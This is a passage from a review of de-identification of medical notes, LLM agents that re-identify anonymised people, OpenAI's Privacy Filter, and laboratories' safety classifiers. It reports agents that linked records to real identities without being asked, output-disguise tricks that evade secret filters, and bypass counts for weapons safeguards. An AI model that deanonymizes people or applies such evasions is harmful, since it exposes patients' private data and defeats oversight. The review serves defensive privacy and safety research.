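Free text has had less attention. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* (2026) draws on a search of attack studies up to November 2024, but focuses on tables because most medical data is stored that way. Tests of text filters often only count missed identifiers. Kuo and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that they did not measure the remaining risk of re-identification.

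### Predicting a borough from a cleaned note

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what a model can learn from notes after filtering. They used Philter to clean 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They then trained BERT to predict six facts about each patient or visit: sex, borough, year, month, type of insurance, and whether the patient's ZIP code had an above-average income.

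The model identified the patient's sex more than 99.7% of the time, which is unsurprising because Safe Harbor doesn't require hospitals to remove it. Its predictions of the patient's borough are more interesting because a filter should remove addresses. The researchers measured these predictions by AUC, which is roughly the chance that the model gives a patient who lives in Brooklyn a higher score for Brooklyn than a patient who doesn't, so guessing gives 50%.

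| What the model could read | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0% |
| The diagnosis only | 58.6% |
| The de-identified note | 78.4% |
| The original note | 82.8% |

The diagnosis helps a little because illnesses are more common in some neighbourhoods than in others. Removing the identifiers lowered AUC by only 4.4 points, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share.

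The table doesn't fully support that conclusion. The researchers don't report how many identifiers Philter missed, and the hospital system has three locations, so a clinic name it missed could reveal the borough. Even on the original notes, the model's AUC was only 82.8%. A model that could read every patient's home address should predict the borough almost perfectly, which suggests that many notes never contained an address. If so, the filter had little location information to remove.

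### From a borough to a person

A borough of New York can have more than a million residents, so predicting it is a long way from naming a patient. Jiang and colleagues therefore simulated an attack on about 17,000 patients whose notes they had kept out of training. The attacker predicts the six facts from a note, searches a patient database for everyone who matches, and picks one of them at random. The chance of success is:

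chance of re-identification = chance that the patient is in the matching group × 1 / size of the group

The attacker can accept several likely answers for each fact, such as Brooklyn or Queens. This makes the group more likely to include the patient, but also larger. The researchers tried every combination and reported the best result.

The six facts have 2 × 6 × 10 × 12 × 2 × 2 = 5,760 possible combinations. If a database held all 170,283 patients and they were spread evenly, about 30 would share each combination. An attacker who got all six facts right 10% of the time would then name the right patient roughly 0.1 × 1/30 = 0.33% of the time.

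The highest re-identification risk in the study was 0.34%, or about one patient in 290. An attacker who always guessed the most common answers would succeed at most 0.0091% of the time, or about once in 11,000. The notes therefore made the attack about 37 times as effective.

This result depends on several assumptions:

- **The attacker has labelled notes.** Someone has to train the model on notes from patients whose borough, insurance and other details are known. The model did better than chance with only 1,000 such notes, but they came from the same hospital and had gone through the same filter.
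- **The attacker has a complete list of patients.** The list must also include details such as the month of the note and the type of insurance. A hospital employee might have this, but a stranger with a voter list would not. The researchers acknowledge that an incomplete list would make the attack harder.
- **The errors are independent.** The researchers multiply the success rates for the six facts. But borough, income and insurance are related, so a model that gets one right may be more likely to get the others right too. In that case, multiplying would underestimate the risk.
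- **A lucky guess counts as a re-identification.** Even at the highest risk, the attacker names the wrong person more than 99% of the time and can't tell which guesses are right.

The last assumption also leaves out that a real attacker with 30 candidates could reread the note for a job, an accident or a family detail and check each candidate online. Jiang and colleagues call their estimate a conservative lower bound for this reason. That description is fair for an attacker who already has the patient list and the labelled notes, but not for one who has neither.

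They also apply the 0.34% to the 278 million people who live in US cities and estimate that more than 800,000 patients are exposed. This doesn't follow from their formula, because a larger database has more people in each matching group. With 278 million people and the same 5,760 combinations, about 48,000 people would share each one, so an attacker working nationally would need to predict much more than six facts.

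### Attackers who already have some of the records

Another New York study reported a much higher rate. Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, used notes about heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine. One network turned each filtered note into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each patient's profile, which could include a birth date, address and record number. The system then chose the profile that best matched the note. After a learned filter had masked more than 20% of the text, the system matched 9% of notes to the right patient in a database of several thousand.

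The 9% probably overstates the risk for ordinary notes. When the researchers used the first note on file for each patient, accuracy was only 5%. They then picked the notes with the most details from the profile and let the system read more of each one, which raised accuracy in training to 90%. The system had also learned from tens of thousands of notes put through the same filter.

It is also unclear how many of the matches came from details that Safe Harbor allows. About half of the correct matches on heavily masked notes relied on quasi-identifiers. In the researchers' example, the system recognised a patient by age, gender and city, but the filter should have removed the city, which is on the Safe Harbor list. Morris and colleagues therefore provide better evidence that filters leave useful clues behind than that a perfectly filtered note identifies the patient.

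An attacker can also try to fill in the blanks. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, built a system that searches a collection of files for passages related to a masked document, and then has a language model guess what each blank originally contained. The table shows how often one of their models recovered the exact text, depending on what was in the attacker's files:

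| Attacker's files | Wikipedia biographies | Court cases | Synthetic clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 1% | 18% |
| Related documents | 8% | 11% | 19% |
| Also the originals of other documents | 10% | 14% | 42% |
| Also the original of this document | 80% | 66% | 91% |

The paper's headline figure of 80% comes from the last row, where the attacker already has the unmasked document and so has little left to learn. The row above is more worrying for patients. The clinical notes covered only 85 invented patients, many with several notes each, so the attacker's files often included other notes about the same person. A former partner who kept one hospital letter might similarly be able to work out the masked details in later ones. But generated notes may resemble each other more than real ones do, and Charpentier and Lison warn that the way the notes were generated may have given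 the system extra clues.

Someone with access to the original files can find the source of a masked document by searching for the words left around the removed identifiers. In *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, Lison and Anderson (2025) indexed 13,759 European court cases and found that 93% of distinct eight-word phrases appeared in only one case. Searching for one such phrase is enough to link a masked document to its original.

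A small language model then reworded the documents. About 60% of the revealing phrases in the court cases survived when it paraphrased the whole text, but only about 0.2% did when it had a list of the phrases to change. Software that compares documents by meaning still usually ranked the original first, and preventing this would have required removing about half the words. A medical note edited that heavily would be of little use to researchers.

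This attack requires the original documents, so it would mainly come from insiders or thieves. It also matters legally in Europe, where data protection authorities said in 2014 that anonymous data should not be linkable to its source. A hospital that keeps its original notes will find it very hard to make de-identified text meet that test.

### Language-model agents that search the web

The attacks described so far need a trained model or private files. An AI agent with web search needs neither, and in 2026 several researchers tested what such agents can do.

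In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used LLM agents to try to re-identify scientists in interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned published work. The agents found the specific publication for six of these, which revealed its authors and in some cases the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

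In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM agent on 33 of the same scientists' interviews. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. They also tested it on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, the agent identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. The researchers note that these users were easier to find than most anonymous users because they hadn't been hiding their identities.

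In both studies, unlike in the attack by Jiang and colleagues, the agents could decline to answer. When they did name someone, they were right 82% to 90% of the time, which is reliable enough for an attacker to act on.

Agents can also repeat well-known older attacks without specially written software. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents a few slightly altered film ratings and asked them to find the matching person among 1,000 anonymous Netflix users. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original 2008 method. The researchers also picked 40 detailed search histories from data AOL released in 2006, and an agent identified ten of the people behind them.

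In some of their tests, Ko and colleagues asked AI agents only for an ordinary analysis of the data, and Claude 4.5 still linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A researcher who uses an agent to study de-identified notes could therefore learn a patient's name without trying to. Instructions to protect privacy reduced this linking but also made the agents worse at the task.

Removing names from the text may not help much against AI agents. *AgentDoxx* (2026) tested 15 model configurations on transcripts whose authors could be correctly identified. After the researchers masked the names in a sample of these transcripts, at least one configuration still identified 85.3%. Because the sample excluded transcripts that were already safe, this figure is a poor estimate of how many people are at risk overall. In 37% of the cases where a model declined to give a name, it had already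 found the name in its search.

Patients are probably harder to find than these people, because the scientists were describing work they had published and most patients have never published anything about their illness. But an accident, a crime or an unusual job can appear in the news, as in Sweeney's Washington study, and patients who post about their illness online leave even more to match. Newer models are also considerably stronger than those in the early 2026 tests. A test of current agents on real notes that meet Safe Harbor would be more informative than any of these results, if it reported wrong names as well as right ones.

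### When misleading the attacker looks like privacy

A failed attack doesn't prove that the text is safe. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, showed this in November 2026 by comparing several ways of hiding a person's sex and occupation. One common kind of score measures how much the text increases a model's confidence in the true answer:

leakage = (confidence with the text − confidence without it) / (1 − confidence without it)

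Any result below zero counts as zero. Suppose a patient is male, and a model with no text is 50% confident of that. If the note includes "he" and confidence rises to 95%, leakage is 0.9. If an editor blacks out "he" and confidence is 60%, leakage is 0.2. If the editor writes "she" instead and confidence falls to 10%, leakage is zero, so the false version looks safest.

The researchers tested this on patient descriptions from medical exam questions. They compared an editor that blacks out words revealing a person's sex with one that replaces the same words with their opposites:

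| Edit | Leakage score | AUC for sex | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black out the words | 0.659 | 74% | 24 points |
| Swap the words | 0.536 | 18% | 32 points |

Swapping had the lowest leakage of the eight versions the researchers compared, with an AUC of 18%. But an AUC that low means the model usually ranked men and women the wrong way round, so anyone who reversed its answers would usually be right. When the versions are ranked by distance from 50%, which is chance, swapping drops from first to sixth. When the researchers told the model about the swap, its average confidence in the true answer rose from 25% to 77%.

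The same problem could affect any test that treats an attacker's wrong answers as evidence of privacy, although hospitals are unlikely to swap patients' sexes and a simple rule can't reverse a surrogate chosen at random. The attacker in the test should know how the filter works, since a real attacker may find out.

Changing the attacker model rarely reversed the ranking of two edited texts. It changed the result in 124 of 504 comparisons, but reversed the order in only five. In the other 119, the difference between the texts either became statistically clear or stopped being so.

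### The case that the risk is very low

Ford and colleagues argue that hospitals should share more de-identified text, provided it stays in a secure data environment, a computer system where approved researchers can work on data without taking it away. They compare it to a reference library rather than a lending library. Researchers must complete training and get their project approved, and they and their employer must sign an agreement. Staff can check what researchers do and inspect their work before any results leave the system.

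These controls address linkage directly, because a researcher can't bring in a voter list without permission and the environment can keep web-search agents away from the notes. Much of the work also involves little reading, because researchers mostly use software to extract facts from thousands of notes.

For text with surrogates, Ford and colleagues express the risk as a product:

risk = chance of a missed identifier × chance that an attacker recognises it × chance that an attacker gets access

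They put the first factor at about 1% to 3% for the best filters and the other two close to zero. Their estimate for the second factor is too low, because attackers in later tests recognised between 27% and 68% of the missed identifiers. Most of the protection therefore has to come from restricting access. The formula also leaves out the risk that someone identifies a patient by linking the rest of the note to other information, although restricting access reduces that risk too.

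The record of actual harm supports their view. Ford and colleagues know of no case in which sharing health data for research in the UK led to re-identification or harm. They also found no reports of either from MIMIC-III, which thousands of outsiders could have applied to use over many years. A US study looked for harm after leaks and hacks exposed more than 90 million health records between 2019 and 2021 and found none.

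But most of the 90 million records came from hospitals' own servers or emails and were not de-identified research data. If nobody could trace harm even to those records, a lack of reports may partly reflect how hard harm is to trace. A patient who loses a job offer is unlikely to learn that a leaked note was the reason.

Secure environments also can't stop a researcher from recognising someone. Ford and colleagues give the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. A neighbour who read that note could identify the patient without another dataset, and could look up anything else at home. But this kind of recognition affects one patient at a time, and the neighbour would have to be an approved researcher on a project with access to the note.

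Withholding the text also has drawbacks. Much of the useful information in mental health records is in notes, so restricting research to coded data leaves out some patients more than others. Researchers have published more than 300 papers using CRIS, the London database.

### What divides the two sides

Jiang and colleagues and Ford and colleagues seem to disagree about whether de-identification works, but they are mostly answering different questions:

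| | Jiang and colleagues | Ford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Has labelled notes and a full patient list | Must first pass checks on the project, the person and the employer |
| Access | Has a copy of the notes | Can use the notes only inside a controlled system |
| Acceptable risk | Even a small rate is serious across millions of patients | A risk close to zero is worth taking for better research |

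Jiang and colleagues largely agree with Ford and colleagues about access. Jiang's group wants stricter controls for riskier data, and Ford's group describes de-identification as only one of several layers of protection. Their conclusions differ partly because US and UK law differ. A US hospital can sell or publish notes that meet Safe Harbor, whereas in the UK the same notes would usually still count as personal data. The evidence for secure environments therefore can't justify a public release, nor can the 0.34% figure show that a secure environment is unsafe.

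More research could narrow the disagreement about how often attackers can re-identify patients. The government test re-identified two of about 15,000 patients, while the New York simulation estimated a rate roughly 26 times as high for an attacker with far better information. Neither used an agent that could read the whole note and search the web.

Research can't settle how much risk is acceptable, and US law sets no numerical limit. In a release covering a million patients, about 130 people would be re-identified at the rate from the government test and about 3,400 at the rate from the simulation. A patient with a rare disease or an unusual job is also much easier to identify than the average patient.

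Some of that risk brings no benefit to research. In workshops linked to a study of discharge summaries from three Edinburgh hospitals, members of the public said that details such as children's ages should be shared only if the research needed them. By that standard, a study of tremor could keep Carol Huntington's test result and leave out the mention of the lighthouse.

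## How well do these methods stop AI models leaking personal data and secrets?

A hospital filter cleans a document that already exists. An output filter has to clean text that an AI model has only just written, and personal data can get into that text in three ways:

- The model may have memorised it. Models learn by predicting the next word of their training text, and they can learn some passages well enough to repeat them, especially passages that appear many times.
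- The model may have read it in something it was given, such as a customer's file, an inbox or a web page.
- The model may have inferred it. The agents that named anonymous scientists from their interviews did this by putting together clues from several places.

Leaks are easiest for a company to check for when the details come from documents it gave the assistant. If the assistant has read one customer's file, ordinary software can search the reply for the names and numbers in that file, much as CRIS searches notes for the details a hospital has on record. Checking for text the model memorised in training is harder because the training data may be enormous. A fact the model inferred may not be written down anywhere, so the software may have no record to compare with the reply.

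### What a model trained on patient notes revealed

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, June 2026) measured how much a model memorised from patient notes. The researchers further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small US family practices. The notes still contained names and other identifiers, and the training went through them three times.

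The researchers then acted as attackers who already knew something about a patient. They gave the model those facts, had it write a clinical note, and checked whether the note revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses. The table shows AUC for two of them, where guessing gives 50%:

| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, job and number of children | 51% | 58% |
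| These details and the patient's name | 61% | 55% |
| These details, the name and some medications | 62% | 67% |
| Appointment details | 91% | 82% |
| Appointment details and the reason for the visit | 95% | 81% |

The appointment details were the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the clinician's name and the location of the practice. Anyone who sees an appointment reminder might know most of these.

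A model could also predict a diagnosis from a patient's age and sex. The researchers ran the same test on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, to separate prediction from memorisation. With appointment details, AUC for these patients was 29 points lower for abortion and 32 points lower for HIV. With only the basic personal details, AUC was the same on average, so the model was not using memorised notes.

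The model also copied a lot of text. When the researchers supplied only appointment details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one run of 30 tokens that also appeared in that patient's training notes. These generated notes drew on an average of 2.8 notes from the patient's record.

Much of the copied text revealed nothing about the patient. The researchers wrote patterns to recognise template text, such as section headings and standard lists of normal findings, and treated everything else as clinically revealing. By this measure, 36% of the copied tokens were template text. When the researchers checked 100 passages of each kind, the patterns had correctly sorted all of the template passages and 94 of the revealing ones. They also searched the whole training set and found that 45% of the copied passages appeared in other patients' notes too.

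Checking for copied text was also a poor way to detect disclosed diagnoses, because a note can reveal HIV by mentioning a drug or a symptom. The researchers therefore used another language model, GPT-5, to check whether each generated note disclosed the diagnosis in any form. A filter that blocks only exact copies of training text would miss facts that a model reveals in different words.

The results probably overstate the risk for most medical models. Every patient in the training data had at least one of the six diagnoses, and about half of the patients in each test had the diagnosis being tested. When the model had appointment details and reported an abortion, it was right 98% of the time. Only about 8% of the patients in the training data had a recorded abortion, and at the same error rates, the model would have been right roughly 80% of the time across all of those patients. The researchers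 also tested just one model, before the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. They note that this training could suppress copying or make the model more likely to answer an attacker's questions.

An ordinary de-identification filter on the output would do little against this attack. It removes names and keeps diagnoses, but here the attacker already has the name and wants the diagnosis. Filtering the notes before training would make more sense, so that the model is never trained on Carol Huntington's name next to her test result. Ronaghi and colleagues did not test this, and any identifiers the filter missed would still be in the training data.

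### How OpenAI's Privacy Filter works

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds personal data and secrets in text and is small enough to run on a laptop. Its model card, by OpenAI (2026), defines eight labels:

- private person: a private person's name, including usernames that identify someone
- private address: a specific location associated with a private person
- private email: an email address that someone uses personally or that identifies a private person
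- private phone: a private person's phone number
- private date: a date of birth or another date that identifies a private person
- private URL: a web or IP address that points to a particular private individual or that only a limited group is supposed to see
- account number: a credit card, bank account or other account number
- secret: a password, an API key (a code that gives software access to a service) or another credential

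The word "private" is hard to apply consistently. In the example email in OpenAI's announcement, the filter masks a product's planned launch date, which doesn't seem to identify anyone.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is similar in design to the learned filters that researchers have trained on hospital notes. OpenAI retrained a small language model to label every token in one pass instead of writing text. A decoder then chooses the sequence of labels with the highest total score.

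Users can adjust six numbers that the decoder adds to these scores, for example when a span begins or when harmless text continues. Some settings can raise recall without retraining but cause more false alarms, as when Hartman and colleagues lowered the score for harmless text. Others can favour precision. Changing what the labels mean requires further training.

OpenAI's main test of Privacy Filter used PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of synthetic texts in six languages. After OpenAI corrected some of the collection's labels with simple rules, the filter found 98% of the sensitive tokens with a precision of 94%. OpenAI then had GPT-5.4 review the details that the filter had flagged but the collection had not labelled. GPT-5.4 judged about 10,000 of them to be personal data, and human reviewers agreed with all 100 decisions they checked. No longer counting those 10,000 details as false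 alarms raised precision to 97%.

A second test measured how much the filter depends on the surrounding words. OpenAI generated short examples such as "This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571", then others with the clue after the number or with no clue at all. The table shows recall:

| Type of detail | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97% | 96% |
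| Name | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Phone number | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Date | 89% | 50% | 22% |
| Secret | 71% | 42% | 36% |
| Address | 41% | 37% | 21% |

A filter may understandably miss a number that appears without context, since it could be a part number or a measurement. But chatbots often reply this way. If a user asks for Peter's phone number, the model may answer only "555-0142", and only the question shows whose number it is. An output filter should therefore probably read the user's message along with the reply.

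In another test, a text stated that "marigold" would stand for an account number and gave the number much later. Recall also fell as the distance between this clue and the number grew. OpenAI says this was probably because the training data contained few such cases.

### Why it finds so little in hospital notes

Burkin ran Privacy Filter at its default settings on the nursing notes and discharge summaries used to test the layered filter, and on a set of synthetic clinical search queries:

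| Text | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing notes | 33% | 59% |
| Discharge summaries | 29% | 96% |
| Synthetic search queries | 70% | 97% |

Learned filters usually lose some accuracy on unfamiliar notes, but a fall from 98% to about 30% is unusually large. Wrong labels and imprecise boundaries can't explain it, because Burkin counted an identifier as caught if the filter flagged any part of it, under any label.

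Different definitions could explain some of it. Burkin scored the filters against Safe Harbor, which covers the day and month of an ordinary clinic visit. Privacy Filter covers only dates that identify a private person. It also has no label for hospitals, and it may not treat a doctor at work as a private person.

Two companies that sell competing software tried to allow for this by counting only the types of detail that both Privacy Filter and their own tool cover. John Snow Labs found that Privacy Filter had 64% recall on its clinical notes, including 56% for dates and 25% for addresses. *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (Steele, 2026) reports that Tonic.ai found 38% recall on health records. Both companies had an interest in a low score, and outsiders can't check either result because the data is private.

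Burkin's results are about 67 percentage points below the 98% on PII-Masking-300k. If missing types of label explained the whole gap, recall on the shared types should be close to 98%. A recall of 64% suggests they explain about half of it, and 38% suggests about a tenth. The three tests used different notes and counted catches differently, so even this range is uncertain.

The estimate also leaves out differences in how the shared types are defined. John Snow Labs counted every doctor as a private person and every country as a private address. One of Steele's examples of a missed email address is a tea company's address for orders, which OpenAI's definition would not cover. Definitions may therefore account for more of the gap than estimated.

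However, the filter also misses details that its own labels cover. In OpenAI's test with clues, it found only 41% of addresses, even though the words just before them made clear what they were. In the discharge summaries, Burkin had put 12,632 names into the blanks that matched none of the rules. Privacy Filter found only 8,359 identifiers of any kind, so it missed at least 4,273 of these names, or 34%. Some of the missed names may have belonged to staff, but probably not all of them did.

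Medical subject matter doesn't seem to be the main reason the filter missed so much in Burkin's hospital notes. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the filter on SPY, a synthetic dataset that includes medical questions. Recall was 82%, far higher than on the hospital notes, although precision was only 32%. SPY labels only details about the person asking the question, so flagging a relative's name counts as a false alarm, even though the filter's own definition covers that name. SPY's questions are probably much tidier than notes written by busy nurses.

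### How much tuning helps

OpenAI also used SPY, including its legal questions, to show how well the filter adapts to a new definition:

| Share of SPY's training data used | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 41.4% | 54.5% |
| 1% | 87.1% | 88.8% | 87.9% |
| 10% | 96.0% | 96.3% | 96.2% |

Most of the improvement was in precision, so the filter seems to have learned mainly whose details to flag. Recall also rose because the filter learned to recognise more of SPY's unusual account numbers.

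The same approach may not work with every model. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older transformer, on SPY's medical questions, and the model's F1 score stayed below 48% even with all the training data. But Uppala went through the data only three times, whereas OpenAI's best result with 10% of the data came after 39 rounds.

Tuning also helped on the real documents in Steele's test. After training on 500 documents, split evenly between health records and three other kinds of text, Privacy Filter had an F1 of 92% on health records. Training on 100 documents hardly improved it. A hospital could therefore get much better results by tuning the filter, but it would first have to mark up some of its own notes, as with the older learned filters.

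Adjusting the decoder is easier but less effective. Steele tried 30 combinations of settings on four short examples containing 15 sensitive items. With the most aggressive settings, the filter found 14 of them, but it flagged about five times as much text as before and labelled words such as "please" and "wholesale" as people. Four examples are too few for a reliable measurement, but the false alarms suggest that the default settings are not the only problem.

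OpenAI gives similar advice. In the August version of *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) warn that the filter does not guarantee anonymity, legal compliance or safety. They expect it to miss some uncommon names, initials and regional naming styles, and to remove some public names and places by mistake. They recommend testing it on local text before use and keeping human reviewers for sensitive work, including medicine.

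### What the benchmark scores leave out

The 98% recall on PII-Masking-300k also depends on how the dataset's makers defined personal data. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) wrote detailed definitions for 12 types of identifier and had GPT-5 Mini relabel a related dataset from the same publisher, AI4Privacy. For five types, including passport and credit card numbers, 59% to 86% of the examples labelled in either version were labelled only in the original.

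Many of those labels had little support in the text. For example, the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" is labelled as a passport number in the original version, though it could just as well be a ticket number. Words that name the type of identifier, such as "passport", appeared in 54% of the examples labelled in both versions but in 0.24% of those labelled only in the original.

The new labels are not always better. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the disagreements in these five types and agreed with the new labels about 70% of the time. Some of the removed numbers had a recognisable national format, such as that of a Swiss social security number. Using the original labels probably matters less for Privacy Filter than for more specialised tools, because Privacy Filter puts passport, tax and card numbers under the same label. A high score may still come partly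 from flagging any code that looks official.

Another problem is that a phone number in a chatbot's reply may be real, invented for an example or already partly hidden. *REDACT* (2026), a newer benchmark in 25 languages, was designed to record these distinctions because, according to the paper, no public benchmark did. A filter tested without these distinctions could score well and still block a harmless letter template.

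### Passwords and access keys

OpenAI tested how well its Privacy Filter detects credentials on CredData, a collection of code that contains real credentials along with placeholders and other strings that resemble them. The filter found 96.5% of the tokens in real credentials, but about a quarter of the tokens it flagged were not part of real credentials. Its F1 score was 84% when OpenAI scored individual tokens and 62% when the filter had to mark each credential exactly.

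That difference matters more for some secrets than for others. Half of a long random key may be useless to a thief, but most of a short password could make the rest easy to guess. Marking too much text as secret can also break the code around the credential.

The filter seems to find secrets more reliably in code than in conversation. In the test with clues, which used ordinary sentences, recall for secrets was only 71% even when the clue came first. OpenAI trained the filter to tell real secrets from fake ones in software, which may explain the difference. OpenAI still warns that the filter can miss new credential formats and secrets split across several pieces of code, and can mistake sample keys and other random-looking strings for real secrets.

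Chatbot users can also try to get a secret past a filter by asking for it in an unusual form, which nurses have no reason to use when they write down a phone number. OpenAI tested several such forms on a mixture of personal data and secrets. Recall was 63% when the text contained extra spaces, 67% when it spelled out digits as words, and 69% when it used the phonetic alphabet ("charlie", "oscar"). Precision fell to 27% with the phonetic alphabet, partly because many of the code words are also names.

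A company knows its own credentials, so it can use software to search each reply for every active key and for common ways of disguising it. This would not catch a key that belongs to someone else.

### When the same name is fine in one answer and a breach in another

Suppose a clinic's assistant has read Carol Huntington's note, which asks staff to phone her son with the result. Several people might ask the assistant about the test:

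| Who asks | Should the assistant give the result? |
|---|---|
| Dr. Osei, who is treating her | Yes |
| Peter, her son | Yes, once it has confirmed who he is |
| Ruth, her sister | Only if Carol agrees |
| A reporter writing about the lighthouse | No |

The assistant's answer could be identical in all four cases: "Carol Huntington does not have Huntington's disease." A filter that reads only this sentence must treat all four requests the same way. If it removes the name, Dr. Osei may not know which patient the answer is about, but if it keeps the name, the reporter learns part of Carol's medical history.

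Privacy researchers often describe this problem using contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the situation, including norms about who receives the information, whom it is about and why it is shared.

Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *RedactionBench*, tested how well people and filters handle such cases. They marked up 200 documents, separating details that are always sensitive from those whose sensitivity depends on context. They then asked 85 people to redact parts of some of these documents. The participants removed 89% of the always-sensitive details but only 48% of the context-dependent ones. Some removed nearly all of the context-dependent details and others hardly any, so they seem to have disagreed about what was private rather than simply made mistakes.

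The researchers also tested 35 models and scored them from 0 to 1. Privacy Filter scored 0.58 and the best large general models scored 0.71. On a smaller set of 48 documents, the large models scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the participants' combined choices. The score usually gives no credit for removing a context-dependent detail, so it mostly measures how well a model finds details that are always sensitive and how precisely it marks them. The large models' higher score is therefore not evidence that they understand context better than people do. The test also contained no user, question or earlier conversation, so it couldn't show whether an assistant would answer Peter and refuse the reporter.

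In 2026 tests by Ko and colleagues, agents identified people during ordinary data analysis without being asked to. A filter on the final answer could remove a name, but judging whether the name belonged there requires seeing the user's request.

OpenAI has trained an internal version of Privacy Filter to distinguish private details from public ones, such as a home address from an official state residence. That would help with presidents and company switchboards, but not with Carol's test result, which is private in all four conversations and should still be included in at least two of them.

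## What changes when the filter must stop dangerous instructions?

A filter can cut an address or a password out of an answer and leave the rest. It usually can't do that with instructions for making a toxin or disabling a power station's controls, so AI companies build filters that block the whole answer or stop it partway.

### How the laboratories' filters work

Anthropic described its method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025):

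1. Staff write a policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution, that describes which content is harmful and which is allowed.
2. They use the policy to generate a large number of example conversations, and add many harmless ones.
3. They train two classifiers on the examples. A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless.
4. One classifier checks the user's message. The other checks the answer while the model is still writing it.

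If a new danger appears, staff can change the policy, generate new examples and train again.

The classifier that checked answers did not receive the question, but some answers, such as a bare phone number, can only be understood alongside it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor that checks the question and answer together.

Running another language model over every conversation is expensive, so the successor starts with a much cheaper check called a linear probe. While the main model writes, it computes thousands of internal numbers for each token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight it learned in training and adds up the results:

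probe score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are the internal numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A high score means the text is probably harmful. The researchers estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate language model would need about 8 billion. The filter uses a running average of the scores, so one odd word is unlikely to stop an answer.

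If the average passes a threshold, a stronger classifier reads the exchange, and the filter combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a trial on a month of real traffic starting in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. In a million exchanges, that would be 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. The second check therefore cleared about 99% of what the probe had flagged. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of checking in stages to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation quickly rejected most candidates.

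The stronger classifier only reads answers that the probe flags, so it can't catch a dangerous answer that the probe misses. The probe therefore needs high recall but can raise many false alarms. The probe uses the model's internal numbers, while the classifier reads the text. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and classifier's scores were less closely related than those of two text classifiers, which probably explains why combining them helped more. Medical detectors that read the same text tended to miss the same identifiers.

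OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a safety document released with the model in September 2026, describes a similar design. Fast classifiers check whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model classifies the answer against a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. For riskier uses, a monitor of the model's internal activity can also pause an answer while another check determines whether to resume it. OpenAI also trains the main model to refuse dangerous requests, and it keeps the biology refusal training separate from the classifiers' training so that the two are less likely to fail together.

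### Published error rates and costs

Neither company reports all three of recall, false-positive rate and added cost for any one of these filters. The table shows the closest available figures, including those for the biology filter on Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), and those from a test of GPT-6 Astra by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks.

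| Filter | Harmful content | Refusals | Added cost | Not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's older design, retested in 2026 | 13 serious bypasses in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% of all traffic | Baseline for the next row | Recall, share of refusals that were wrong |
| Its successor | 1 serious bypass in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% of all traffic | 3.5% of the older design's cost | Recall, share of refusals that were wrong |
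| Fable 5 biology filter, August 2026 | No figure | About 85% fewer questions rerouted than at launch | No figure | Recall, cost |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, SecureBio's test | Refused 82.9% of harmful requests | 4.7% of harmless biology requests | No figure | Cost of the misuse filter |

A serious bypass is a way of asking that got answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons of mass destruction, each with at least half the detail an unfiltered model would give.

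The first version of Anthropic's 2025 filter refused 0.38% of traffic and added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. If the retested version needed the same extra computing, the successor would add about 0.8%.

Anthropic's refusal rates include correct refusals, so they are not false-positive rates. They are also averages over all traffic, most of which probably has nothing to do with weapons or biology. If 1% of traffic were about biology and all refusals were of biology questions, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean refusing 5% of biology questions.

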